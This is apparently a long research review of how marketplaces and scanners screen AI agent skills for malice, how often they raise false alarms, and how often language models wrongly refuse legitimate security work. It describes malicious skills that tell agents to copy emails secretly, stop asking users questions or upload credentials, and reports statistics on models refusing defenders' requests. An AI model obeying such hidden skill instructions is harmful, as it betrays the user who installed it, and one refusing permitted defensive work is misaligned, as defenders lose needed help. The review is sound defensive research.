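At least 261 of skillscan-security's 298 false alarms, or 88%, were avoidable. Skill-vetter had the same files. With Qwen3.6, it caught a larger share of the malicious skills than skillscan-security did and raised only 37 false alarms. The false-positive floor for this set of skills is therefore at most 6.3% at 93% recall.

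The choice of model can matter as much as the scanner's design. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 in skill-vetter raised false alarms from 37 to 182 and increased recall by less than two percentage points.

### What sets off a false alarm

The researchers read up to three findings behind each wrong block and sorted 2,790 of them by cause. Several scanners could flag the same skill, so the percentages below are shares of findings, not of skills.

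The largest cause, at 36%, was access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's machine. Nearly half of these findings concerned normal use of an online service. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent an API key to the ClawCall service, which had issued the key. A skill built to steal keys would also send them over the network, but to a different address.

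Another 19% of findings concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit, such as database queries or shell commands. In just over half of these cases, the code used only local inputs, such as the user's own files. In most of the rest, the scanner misidentified the code. For example, skillscan-security flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as a command that runs newly generated code. Only 1% of the findings in this group pointed to a possible vulnerability, which is not evidence of malice.

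Apparent mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour made up 12%. Some were real, such as overstated features or needlessly broad permissions, but 39% of the apparent mismatches were wrong or poorly supported. For example, Cisco's scanner flagged a skill for using the Bash command line without declaring it, although the skill had declared Bash for running Python. The scanner's rule accepted only the tool's exact name.

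Text that resembled an attempt to manipulate the agent caused 10% of the findings. One skill, for example, told the agent not to ask for permission before starting phase three of a job, but this instruction only kept the job moving. Another 9% concerned installers and external code. One of these findings flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a programmers' utility, because somebody might compromise its download site. In 6%, the scanner could not inspect everything and flagged the uninspected part as a danger. The rest concerned a skill's content (3%), problems with software components (3%) and apparently hidden text (under 1%).

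The study's breakdown of causes suggests that about 23% of all findings were misreadings or unsupported complaints, such as coincidental keyword matches. Roughly another 46% correctly described ordinary behaviour but treated it as a threat, as with clawcall's key. Most of these errors should be avoidable, because the evidence against them is usually in the skill's own files.

Alarms about installers and uninspected code, which make up about 16% of findings, are harder to avoid. The program that an installer downloads is not in the skill's folder, and some malicious skills look much like legitimate ones. One, supposedly for analysing lost Bitcoin, told users to download and run a program called "openclaw-agent". Scanners also miss attacks of this kind. In 92 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter identified malicious instructions but passed the skill because the folder contained no code to carry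 them out. A scanner could download the program and inspect it, but this would require information the scanner doesn't currently have, and the attacker could replace the program later.

Offensive tools seem to play a small part in this list, but the study does not count security tools separately. The closest category, objections to a skill's content, makes up 3% of the findings, which should not be read as security tools' true share. The category includes vibetrader, which GPT-5.4 faulted for placing live trades without risk warnings, and it probably excludes password auditors, which would fall under credential access. By comparison, security tools caused half of SkillScan's false alarms.

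Tests on other software provide clearer evidence that ordinary programs set off alarms. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) ran several detectors on 1,147 code repositories containing 4,846 benign tools for AI agents. The repositories' named categories, such as productivity, search and databases, did not include security. The category results imply that an LLM-based Tencent scanner flagged about 38% of the repositories and Bandit, a program that looks for insecure Python code, about 63%. Many of Bandit's flags may correctly warn of careless code, but they are false alarms if a marketplace treats them as signs of malice. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines, flagged none of the repositories but missed at least 98% of the malicious tools of every type.

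### What better instructions gained

The researchers used their list of causes to rewrite skill-vetter's instructions. They added an instruction not to dismiss an attack the agent had already identified on grounds such as the skill containing no code. They also added guidance on what not to count as an attack, such as logging in to a service or installing a package from a trusted source.

They tested both versions three times with each of three models, on 300 new skills from each of two datasets and on a third dataset not used in the analysis. The largest gain was with GPT-5.4 on the first dataset, where false alarms on 150 benign skills fell from an average of 66.3 to 8.7. Missed attacks also fell, from 10.7 to 6.3, so about 87% of the original false alarms could be avoided without missing more attacks. Across all three datasets, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate fell from about 31% to 6%.

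The other models started with fewer false alarms and improved less. False alarms fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset and did not change in the ninth, but missed attacks increased in three of the nine. With Qwen3.6 on the unfamiliar dataset, average misses rose from 109 to 114 of 154 malicious skills, which outweighed the one false alarm avoided.

One of the new instructions tells the agent that exploit examples, test payloads and scanners "are not attacks by themselves", and to look for use that goes beyond authorised testing. This probably stops the agent from flagging many legitimate tools, but a statement in a file that testing is authorised doesn't prove that it is.

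*SkillGate* also shows what a language model can add to rules. Its scanner searches each skill with 530 patterns and sends only the matching passages to a model. On 1,500 benign skills from public repositories, the patterns alone flagged 27.1%, and adding the model cut this to 1.13%. That avoided 389 false alarms, but the scanner missed 20 more attacks and recall fell from 90.0% to 76.9%, so some of the reduction came from being less strict. SkillGate still did better on both measures than Cisco's scanner, which, using only rules, flagged 17.4% of the benign skills at its best setting and caught 47.3% of the malicious ones. The attacks were hand-made, though, and real ones may be harder to separate from benign skills.

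Some errors are partly due to chance. In the six-scanner study, skills in one set from real marketplaces were scanned three times with Qwen3.6. AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of them, and skill-vetter on 33.3%. The files were identical each time, so missing information cannot fully explain these errors. Taking the majority verdict of several runs might remove some of them, but it would take more computation, and the study did not test it.

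### The skills that tests leave out

The six-scanner study classified skills from real marketplaces by intent and harm. A skill is *malicious* if its author means to compromise the user. It is *suspicious* if reviewers cannot reliably determine the intent, for example because it contains unexplained hidden instructions. If the intent is legitimate, the skill is *risky* when its behaviour could do damage and *benign* when reviewers find nothing harmful.

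The researchers excluded the risky and suspicious skills because the scanners do not explicitly distinguish those categories. The excluded skills are the most likely to fall in the overlap that creates the false-positive floor. The password skill would probably count as risky, since it can do serious damage but does not work against the person who installs it. The grid also does not account for that person's intent.

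The researchers excluded about as many skills from real marketplaces as they reclassified as benign. Of the 350 distinct marketplace skills that earlier datasets had labelled malicious, they confirmed 243, reclassified 53 as benign and excluded 54 as risky or suspicious. The other 538 benign skills in the test came from datasets with constructed attacks, and the researchers kept those datasets' labels.

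The published scores imply that skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 wrongly blocked nine of the 53, or 17%, compared with 6.3% of all benign skills. If the 54 excluded skills were all legitimate, its false-positive rate on marketplace skills could be from 8% to 59%, depending on how many of them it blocked. These figures don't estimate the rate for a whole marketplace, because somebody had already mistaken every skill in this group for malicious. But the wide range shows how much the result depends on the skills the test left out.

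One of the review's datasets consisted of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. The new reviewers agreed on only 95 of them, judging 34 to be benign and 28 to be risky or suspicious. By their stricter standard, the confirmed base rate of malicious skills in that study falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%.

Generating benign skills specifically for a test can also avoid ambiguity. In the test mentioned earlier, SkillFortify, the scanner in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, flagged none of the 270 generated benign skills and caught 92.6% of the malicious ones.

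Wang and colleagues later ran SkillFortify on skills from other sources in their MaliciousSkillBench tests. It flagged 272 of the 545 benign skills (49.9%) and only 25.3% of the malicious ones. All 272 false alarms were among the 455 benign skills from other sources. SkillFortify flagged none of the other 90, which came from its own benchmark.

Detectors that learn from examples have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues trained one to recognise malicious skills from the words in their instructions. When the training and test skills came from the same sources, it flagged 9.4% of the benign ones. On skills from new sources, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, apparently because it had learned to treat unfamiliar writing as dangerous. Adjusting for the imbalance in the training data lowered the 62.4% to 43.3%, so some of these errors were avoidable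 even without more training examples.

### Agreement between scanners and the middle verdict

A marketplace that runs several scanners might try to reduce false alarms by acting only when two of them agree. Koc and colleagues provide figures for testing this idea on the ClawHub registry, where at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 of 67,453 skills. Of those flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, usually SkillSpector, and all three scanners flagged just 468.

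Requiring flags from at least two scanners would cut the alarms to 6,447, but it would also miss most of the 206 skills that the registry eventually classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those skills, the rule-based scanner 26 and SkillSpector 14. These 190 flags covered 156 different skills, so at most 34 skills had two or more flags. Recall against the registry's verdicts would therefore be at most 17%.

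The scanners' results differ partly because they are designed to detect different things. VirusTotal compares files with known malware, while SkillSpector flags skills that request too much power or fail to disclose what they do, so a flag from only one scanner is not necessarily a mistake. SkillSpector gave its highest score, 100, to a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files using an existing login, but the registry labelled the skill clean. Koc and colleagues regard both results as correct because the score describes the access the user is granting, not wrongdoing by the skill's author.

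The registry's middle verdict, "suspicious", serves a similar purpose. Koc and colleagues define it as advice to review a skill before trusting it, like an antivirus warning about a potentially unwanted application. One skill rated suspicious controls Roku television devices and came from a known maintainer of the OpenClaw project. Its purpose was genuine, but it accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear access control or adequate disclosure. A user would want to know about these problems even if no attack had occurred.

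The registry labelled 0.3% of skills malicious and 37.8% suspicious, so its false-positive rate depends heavily on whether suspicious skills are rejected too. If only the malicious verdict blocks installation, the rate can be at most about 0.3%. If users or companies also refuse suspicious skills, it could approach 38%. Reviewing all 25,504 suspicious skills at 15 minutes each, the lower end of what the SkillScan researchers needed, would take one person about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

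### Does a skill's project show innocence or reputation?

Many skills belong to larger software projects on GitHub, but scanners usually examine the skill alone. *Context Matters* uses the rest of the project as evidence too. The researchers examined a sample of 2,887 pairings of a skill with its repository, drawn from skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based analysis had flagged as high-risk. Only 15 pairings, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

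A language model read parts of each skill, the repository's introduction and up to three other files. It assessed whether the skill and the repository covered the same subject and had similar code, and whether the repository looked malicious. These answers made up 70% of a context score. The other 30% came from the repository's age, activity, popularity and similar data, which are closer to measures of reputation.

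Reputation had little to do with the 15 cases that remained. Their average score for age, popularity and similar traits was 41.1, close to the whole sample's 42.9, but their scores for fitting the project were clearly lower. The method therefore mainly measures consistency, which is useful evidence against hidden theft, since a calendar project has no obvious reason to read SSH keys. Consistency is much weaker evidence about a hacking tool, because a skill that steals passwords is consistent with a project that openly does the same.

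The counting rule kept a pairing as suspicious only if the repository looked suspicious *and* the model had not categorised it as a security tool. It therefore also excluded the hardest cases from the 15, because security tools could not be counted however people used them. A scanner that applied this rule would spare penetration testers many false alarms, but it would also give attackers a reason to present their projects as security tools.

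The 0.52% figure also doesn't prove that the other 99.48% were benign. Two reviewers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but with a random sample that small, the result is consistent with up to about 15% of the repositories being malicious. The researchers concede that a skilled attacker could build a project whose code and documentation look harmless. They also had to exclude ClawHub, where scanners flagged up to 41.9% of skills, because its skills had no GitHub project to examine.

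Extra context lowers the false-positive floor only if attackers cannot easily fake it or take it over. The same study found 121 marketplace skills, one with 2,032 downloads, whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories. An attacker could have registered the old account names, recreated the repositories and supplied new files under the existing listings.

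## Which features of an artifact do reveal intent?

Some artifacts leave little doubt about their authors' intent. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a skill called math-calculator that was described as an arithmetic tool, but its script also opened a *reverse shell*, which gave someone at a fixed internet address control of the user's command line. A client's contract could not explain this, because people who install a calculator have not agreed to give anyone that access.

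Features like these are mostly signs that an author is deceiving the person who installs the artifact. They can help a screen catch many attacks without blocking legitimate security tools, but they reveal much less about tools that people use against others.

### Features that are hard to explain innocently

Honest developers often document their work badly, but they have little reason to make an agent hide its actions from the user. One of the malicious skills told the agent to blind-copy an outside address on emails without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. Another, Slack Bridge, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. An order to stay silent is weak evidence by itself, since legitimate skills sometimes tell an agent not to interrupt a long job. Such an order is much harder to explain when it hides something the user would probably refuse.

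Many legitimate skills send data to an online service, so the destination is better evidence of intent than the sending itself. Undisclosed network addresses made up 47.2% of the undocumented behaviours that Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded, compared with 11% for obscured code. Etteib and colleagues describe a skill that claimed to prepare software projects for release. It collected every file likely to contain passwords or keys and uploaded them to "team shared storage", which an attacker controlled. The description stated that the upload would happen without confirmation, so the important lie was about who would receive the files. A developer might forget to mention an address that collects crash reports, but collecting them doesn't require the user's private keys.

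A target written into the code would also be suspicious, because general-purpose tools ask the user for one, and naming it suggests that the author had somebody in mind. There is little evidence on how often malicious code names a target. Two of the 157 malicious skills contained private network addresses, which Liu, Chen and colleagues took as a hint that the skills would spread to other machines on the victim's network. But organisations everywhere reuse the same private addresses, so they don't identify a particular victim. Most malicious skills target whoever installs them, so they don't need to name a victim. A penetration tester's script may also name a target, copied from the rules of engagement.

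A gap between what a skill claims and what it does is more common, and a contradiction is stronger evidence of intent than an omission. *SkillConsist* (2026) separates contradictions from omissions by classing each promised behaviour as supported, contradicted or unknown. The publisher behind more than half of the 157 malicious skills told users that their credentials were "never transmitted", but the same skills downloaded and ran a program from an attacker's server. Omissions often have more ordinary causes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports mismatches in software that connects agents to outside tools, but does not accuse the maintainers because documentation can be outdated or incomplete.

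Etteib and colleagues consider shared infrastructure the most reliable signal across a whole marketplace. They found five groups of skills, 19 in all, that appeared to come from independent authors but led to the same live, attacker-controlled domain. Unrelated authors may use the same cloud provider or copy a placeholder address from a tutorial, but they are unlikely to share a private server. Liu, Chen and colleagues also linked three publishers through the software packages their skills shared. That link is weaker because anyone can build on a published package. A scanner that examines one skill at a time, as Etteib and colleagues' does, cannot find these connections.

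Attackers can also do without such disguises: 42 of the 157 malicious skills had no undocumented behaviour.

### From phone apps to agent skills

Researchers were comparing programs' stated purposes with their behaviour long before agent skills existed. In 2014, WhatsApp uploaded the user's contacts to a server when first launched, which made sense for a messaging app but would have been alarming in a calculator. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) describes CHABADA, a system built to detect such mismatches automatically.

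CHABADA identified 30 topics in the descriptions of 22,521 Android apps, such as travel, music and weather. It used these topics to group apps with similar descriptions into 32 clusters. It then listed the sensitive functions in each app's code, meaning those that Android protects with a permission. Finally, it learned which functions were normal in each cluster and ranked the apps by how far they departed from the norm.

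A guide to London restaurants stood out. Like other travel apps, it used the phone's location and the internet, but it also read the user's phone number, device identifier and account list. It secretly sent such information to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

Gorla and colleagues reviewed the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in total. They judged that 42 secretly worked against their users, 20 were dubious and 98 were benign. In a separate test, CHABADA was trained only on benign apps. It flagged 56% of 172 known malicious apps and 16% of benign ones. About four in five of its alarms were false, even though malicious apps were far more common in the test than in a real app store.

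CHABADA made some errors because it compared each app with its neighbours rather than with the exact words of the app's own description. It flagged the music service SoundCloud for recording audio, although users record their own music with it. It also flagged two poker games because, unlike many apps in their cluster, they did not collect sensitive data.

Android's permissions gave CHABADA a fixed list of things to check. *Beyond Maliciousness* points out that agent skills have no comparable list. Four proposals in the official format's repository would add fields for credentials, permissions and similar access, but for now a scanner has to infer what a skill claims to do from ordinary prose.

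*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compares the set of capabilities that a skill declares, *D*, with the set that its code and instructions implement, *A*. Both sets use the same seven categories, which include network access, file access and credentials. The deviation consists of the capabilities that appear in only one set, so it includes both undeclared capabilities and declared ones that are not implemented.

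### How MalSkills follows the data

The scanner in *MalSkills* reconstructs what the parts of a skill do together and has a language model judge the result in context, rather than computing such a deviation. The paper's main example is a skill that supposedly helps engineers fix remote-access problems but steals the keys to their Amazon cloud accounts. No single file reveals the theft. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a "diagnostic bundle", a settings file adds the cloud keys to the bundle and specifies an upload address, and a script sends the bundle there.

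MalSkills first extracts sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. It searches the code with 2,665 rules covering ten programming languages, and a language model looks for operations that the rules miss, including those that exist only as instructions to the agent. At this stage the model has to report facts without deciding whether the skill is malicious. In the example, the facts are two reads and one upload.

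The next step connects these operations in a graph that shows which data each one uses and where the data goes. In the example, the graph leads from the file of cloud keys, through the bundle, to the outside server. This path matters because reading and uploading are both ordinary actions, which a skill that uploaded only an error log would also perform.

MalSkills then compares the graph with known attack patterns and gives a summary to the language model, which judges whether the whole sequence looks malicious. That judgement prevents most of the false alarms. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, the full system caught 92 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 benign ones. Without the model's final judgement, it caught 82 and wrongly flagged 49. Removing only the known patterns left the full system's results unchanged. The test did not isolate the effect of the skill's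 stated purpose, since the model could also use other context.

MalSkills flagged 620 skills across seven registries. The team's reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, including 359 that stole data. The registries had not yet responded to the reports. Precision was 91% on ClawHub but 46% across the other six registries. The known attacks in the test set had come from ClawHub, which may partly explain the difference.

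Many of the 220 unconfirmed flags concerned benign skills that installed software from elsewhere or logged in to a remote service. Reviewers often had to judge these skills by inspecting the program they would download, because a skill's stated purpose can explain why it needs an installer but not what the installer contains.

### Why older detectors transfer badly

Marketplaces could try to reuse detectors made for other purposes. *Supply-chain scanners* look for malicious code in software packages, and *prompt-injection detectors* look for text meant to take control of a language model. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such tools, as well as scanners designed for skills, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular benign ones. The table shows selected results.

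| Tool | Designed for | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Software packages | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| GuardDog | Software packages | 15.4% | 1.2% |
| Attention Tracker | Prompt injection | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt injection | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent skills | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentry's Skill Scanner | Agent skills | 98.4% | 23.4% |

The older tools either flagged nearly everything or missed most attacks, and pairing them did not help. When an alarm from either kind of tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs with the highest recall flagged almost every benign skill. When both had to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

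Guo and colleagues explain this by what each tool examines. A supply-chain scanner checks code and a prompt-injection detector checks for manipulative text, but installing a program or giving the agent a new role may be legitimate or malicious depending on the skill's advertised task. Finding evidence of intent requires comparing the skill's code, instructions and advertised task with each other, and combining the two tools' separate verdicts cannot replace that comparison.

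The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Attention Tracker flagged every skill, which suggests that its usual threshold was also wrong for this material. The benchmark's design also favours the explanation, because Guo and colleagues built a mismatch between purpose and behaviour into 3,214 of the malicious skills by adding attacks to the names and descriptions of real benign skills. The benchmark therefore shows why comparing purpose with behaviour matters for disguised attacks, but it provides little evidence about honestly labelled attack tools.

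### When the label is honest

The password skill has such a label, and its script matches the description, so the sets *D* and *A* are the same and there is no deviation. The skill has no behavior hidden from the person who installs it, sends nothing to an undisclosed address and doesn't specify a victim. A scanner for deception should pass it, whether the tester or the thief installs it.

The comparison can still protect the tester from a malicious copy that also sends the passwords to its author. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a similar trick in a skill for making presentations. Its text was 98.3% identical to that of a legitimate skill, but a few added lines made the agent run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files.

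An author who wants to rob a skill's users usually has to lie to them, because an accurate description would drive them away. The author of a tool for robbing somebody else doesn't have to lie, because thieves want to know what a tool does and an accurate description helps them find it. Gorla and colleagues noticed a milder version of this effect in 2014. If the restaurant guide had been open about its data collection, CHABADA would have grouped it with advertising apps, where it would not have stood out.

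Concealment from the owner of the target machine is much weaker evidence of malicious intent than concealment from the person installing the tool. Attack tools often hide from the target's owner, for example by evading antivirus software or deleting logs, but a tester imitating a skilled intruder may need to do the same with the client's consent.

For these reasons, artifacts reveal their authors' intentions better than their users'. A user's intentions can be worse than the author's, as when thieves misuse Delpy's Mimikatz, or better, as when the German testing manager ran authorised tests with malware that probably came from criminals.

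### Tools with almost no legitimate use

Some tools may seem to reveal their users' intent even when they involve no deception. A ransomware builder, for instance, produces a program that locks a victim's files and displays the buyer's own ransom note and payment details. It is hard to think of many honest reasons to want one.

This is a good argument for blocking such tools, because very few legitimate cases should fall in the overlap. If ten of the 99,500 legitimate skills in the hypothetical marketplace were ransomware builders for research, blocking all ten would raise the false-positive rate by only 0.01 percentage points. AI companies apply similar reasoning to requests in their "prohibited use" categories.

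But malware researchers do need working ransomware. MalSkillBench includes 229 ransomware skills, which Guo and colleagues made to test whether scanners could detect them. They used a language model with its refusals removed, because ordinary models refused to write most of the code-based attacks. They then ran each skill in an isolated container. A screen with access only to the finished files could not identify them as research, because the skills had to behave like real attacks to be useful in the test.

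Adversary emulation, in which testers copy the methods of a particular group of attackers, is a weaker reason to allow ransomware builders. A client may want to know whether its staff would notice files being locked and could restore them from backups. Testers can find this out without a working payment page, using a program that encrypts only dummy files and keeps the key. They might still want the real program to check whether the client's defences recognise it.

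Blocking ransomware builders for the general public therefore seems reasonable, but it relies on the odds rather than on evidence about the particular user. The few researchers who need one would face a false-positive rate of 100%. Liu, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when sharing their own malicious samples by asking about the recipient. They publish their labels and detection rules openly, but anyone who wants the full samples must state their institution and intended use and agree not to share them further.

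Most dual-use tools, such as port scanners and password utilities, have many more legitimate users than ransomware builders do, so banning them would stop far more honest work.

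## How often do language models refuse legitimate security work?

A penetration tester who can't get a password utility from a marketplace can ask a language model to write one, but the model may refuse. Published rates of *false refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests, range from about 2% to 100%. Some of this spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from which requests researchers test and what they count as a refusal.

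### Two sets of requests and a judge

To measure false refusal properly, researchers need two sets of requests. One contains legitimate requests that sound alarming, and the share of these that a model refuses is its false-refusal rate. The other contains harmful requests, and the share of these that it refuses is its recall. Researchers usually identify refusals with another language model or a list of typical phrases. As with other screens, the two rates need to be interpreted together.

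*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, April 2024) introduced this pair of measurements for cyber requests. The researchers had noticed that teaching a model to reject unsafe prompts can make it reject benign ones too, so they assembled "borderline" prompts on topics that included cyber defence. Each prompt had to look as if it might be malicious but actually be benign. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B, a coding model, refused 70%.

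For their harmful set, Bhatt and colleagues wrote requests for help with ten categories of attack from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Models complied with 28% of these requests on average, down from 52% in tests of a partly different group of models a few months earlier. But one of the requests labelled harmful is for a script that scans a network for vulnerable services, which a penetration tester would also need. Bhatt and colleagues concede that many of the test prompts "could be equally construed as safe or unsafe". Refusing to write the scanning script counts as a correct answer, so some of the apparent gain in catching harmful requests may come from refusing requests that testers legitimately make.

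Researchers still use the borderline prompts, but with newer judges. They have also added short coding requests, questions from a real competition and tests of agents.

### Requests for code

Most tests of malicious coding measure how often models refuse malicious requests, but not how often they refuse legitimate ones. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections of prompts used in such tests. In one, RMCBench, eleven models refused 28.7% of requests for malicious code. In another, MalwareBench, 29 models refused 60.9% of plainly worded requests. The higher figure does not show that models improved, because the collections use different requests and judges. A few collections add legitimate requests for comparison. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign counterparts, but only about ten of the harmful requests concern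 malware or hacking.

A judge's error rate can also be larger than the differences between models. In a check of 300 answers from MalwareBench, GPT-4o agreed with human experts about 80% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B about 69%.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports both errors for the same models. It reuses the 750 borderline prompts from CyberSecEval 2, which are mostly wordy requests for code and scripts, and that benchmark's 1,000 requests for help with attacks. It replaces both original judges. The one for attacks raised false alarms over harmless explanations of concepts, and the one for refusals only matched patterns. The last column below comes from a third set, made up of 1,000 conversations in which university teams tried to make an earlier PurpCode model misbehave.

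| Model | Borderline requests not properly answered | Unsafe answers to plain attack requests | Unsafe answers to the university teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| PurpCode-32B | 7.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 7.5% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 1.7% | 6.1% |

Qwen3-32B failed on about 169 of the borderline prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 29. Sonnet 4 also gave fewer unsafe answers to the plain attack requests. Both models had the same text and the same general safety instructions, so at least 140 of Qwen3-32B's failures (83%) were avoidable, and the false-positive floor for these two sets is at most 3.9% at 99.7% recall. However, the plain attack requests are very easy to recognise. Sonnet 4 gave the most unsafe answers in the last column, so its low rate of false refusals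 may be partly due to a greater willingness to answer.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues trained their own model in two stages. It first learned written safety rules, then received rewards both for handling dangerous requests safely and for answering legitimate security questions. In a version with a smaller model, the two stages together cut failures on borderline prompts from 9.9% to 2.1%. Unsafe answers to the plain attack requests rose from 0.9% to 3.8%, which the researchers attribute to randomness. An unlucky choice of prompts can't explain an increase that large, but a second training run might have produced a different result.

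An older method, SafeCoder, had a much worse effect on the same small model, raising failures on borderline prompts to 73.7% while hardly changing the rate of unsafe answers. Some of these failures may not be refusals, because the judge also counts irrelevant answers as failures. The model's score on an ordinary programming test fell from 79.9% to 48.8%, so SafeCoder probably damaged its general ability to answer.

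The PurpCode paper also introduces XSCode, a set of 589 short requests for ordinary code that contain security vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 15.3% of these and PurpCode-32B on 6.5%. A model fails if it either refuses or writes code with a security flaw, so the false-refusal rates may be lower.

Refusal rates should also be measured separately for requests for code and requests for knowledge. One person might ask a model to write a keylogger, which records what someone types, while another asks how one works. Young and Moody's *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) argues that a single refusal rate for a mixture of the two has no clear meaning. Five language models sorted 3,133 prompts from four collections into the two groups and agreed unanimously on 69.3% of them. The paper adds that no prompt was too ambiguous to reach a majority of three, but five judges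 choosing between two labels always produce such a majority. The labels also do not record whether a request is legitimate.

### Students defending a network

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students were asking for help while under attack, not writing test prompts, so their requests show what defenders want from a model when they are short of time.

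The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't show how often current models refuse, but the study's requests are still useful.

Refusals varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a machine's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
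| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The refusal rate for system hardening is harder to explain than the rate for malware analysis, because attackers seldom want to make a machine more secure.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven alarming words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups consist of different requests that students happened to send, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as semantically equivalent. Someone who writes "payload" is often asking for something different from someone who doesn't, so the 2.72-fold difference in refusal rates cannot be attributed to vocabulary alone.

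The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a request contained alarming words or claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. This is further evidence that the models probably respond to how closely an entire request resembles an attack, rather than simply to certain words. That tendency is harder to train away than a reaction to a word such as "shell".

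The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that claimed authorisation with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of requests without such phrases. The rate was 50.0% when a request claiming authorisation also contained an alarming word, but the published percentages imply that this group had only about ten requests, so that figure deserves little weight.

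The larger comparison has problems too. The list of phrases included "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus product, would count as a claim of authorisation. People may also be more likely to explain themselves when they know a request sounds bad, so the request could have caused both the explanation and the refusal.

To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests without the claims of authorisation, which lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, a fall of roughly ten requests. In one case, Llama had refused to help write a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, as training for a competition, but agreed when the request described a "cybersecurity challenge" instead. However, the study describes rewriting only the requests that models had refused. A model's answers vary between attempts, so sending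 those requests again unchanged would probably also have produced some answers. The study is fairly good evidence that claiming authorisation did not help these students, but weaker evidence that it hurt them.

The study counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list. The list included warnings such as "potentially malicious" and "could be misused for", which can easily appear in a complete and useful answer. An answer about malware is especially likely to contain "potentially malicious". This scoring method may therefore account for some of the high refusal rate for malware analysis and some of the apparent effect of alarming words.

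The true refusal rate in the full data could be above or below the 12.2% that the judge counted. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the judge had counted 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their published rates upper bounds, but the check does not establish that. The judge and the people agreed on 80% of the answers, so the judge wrongly counted 35 answers as refusals and missed five refusals. Missed refusals matter more in the full data, where the judge classed a much smaller share of answers as refusals. If its refusals and non-refusals were wrong at the same rates there, about 102 of its 291 refusals were wrong and it missed about 105 others, leaving the total almost unchanged. Five misses are too few for a reliable correction.

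The competition data also contain no requests from attackers, so we can't calculate recall to compare with the 12.2%. Llama's low refusal rate could reflect either good judgement about defenders or a willingness to help anyone.

### Agents that can inspect the target

A language model working as an agent can inspect the system it is about to attack, which a chatbot usually cannot. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that agents should do this before deciding whether to refuse. It divides targets into three groups. Agents should always refuse to attack "red" targets, which are government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always help with "green" ones, such as practice servers. All other targets are "yellow", and the decision depends on context.

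The researchers tested eight models on 20 web vulnerabilities, five times each. In one test, the agent saw bare practice servers under the web addresses of real organisations in the red group. The right response was to help, because the agent could find out by examining the server that it was a dummy. In another test, the researchers placed pages with planted flaws inside real production websites, and the right response was to refuse.

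| Model | Refused on practice servers (an error) | Refused on real sites (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

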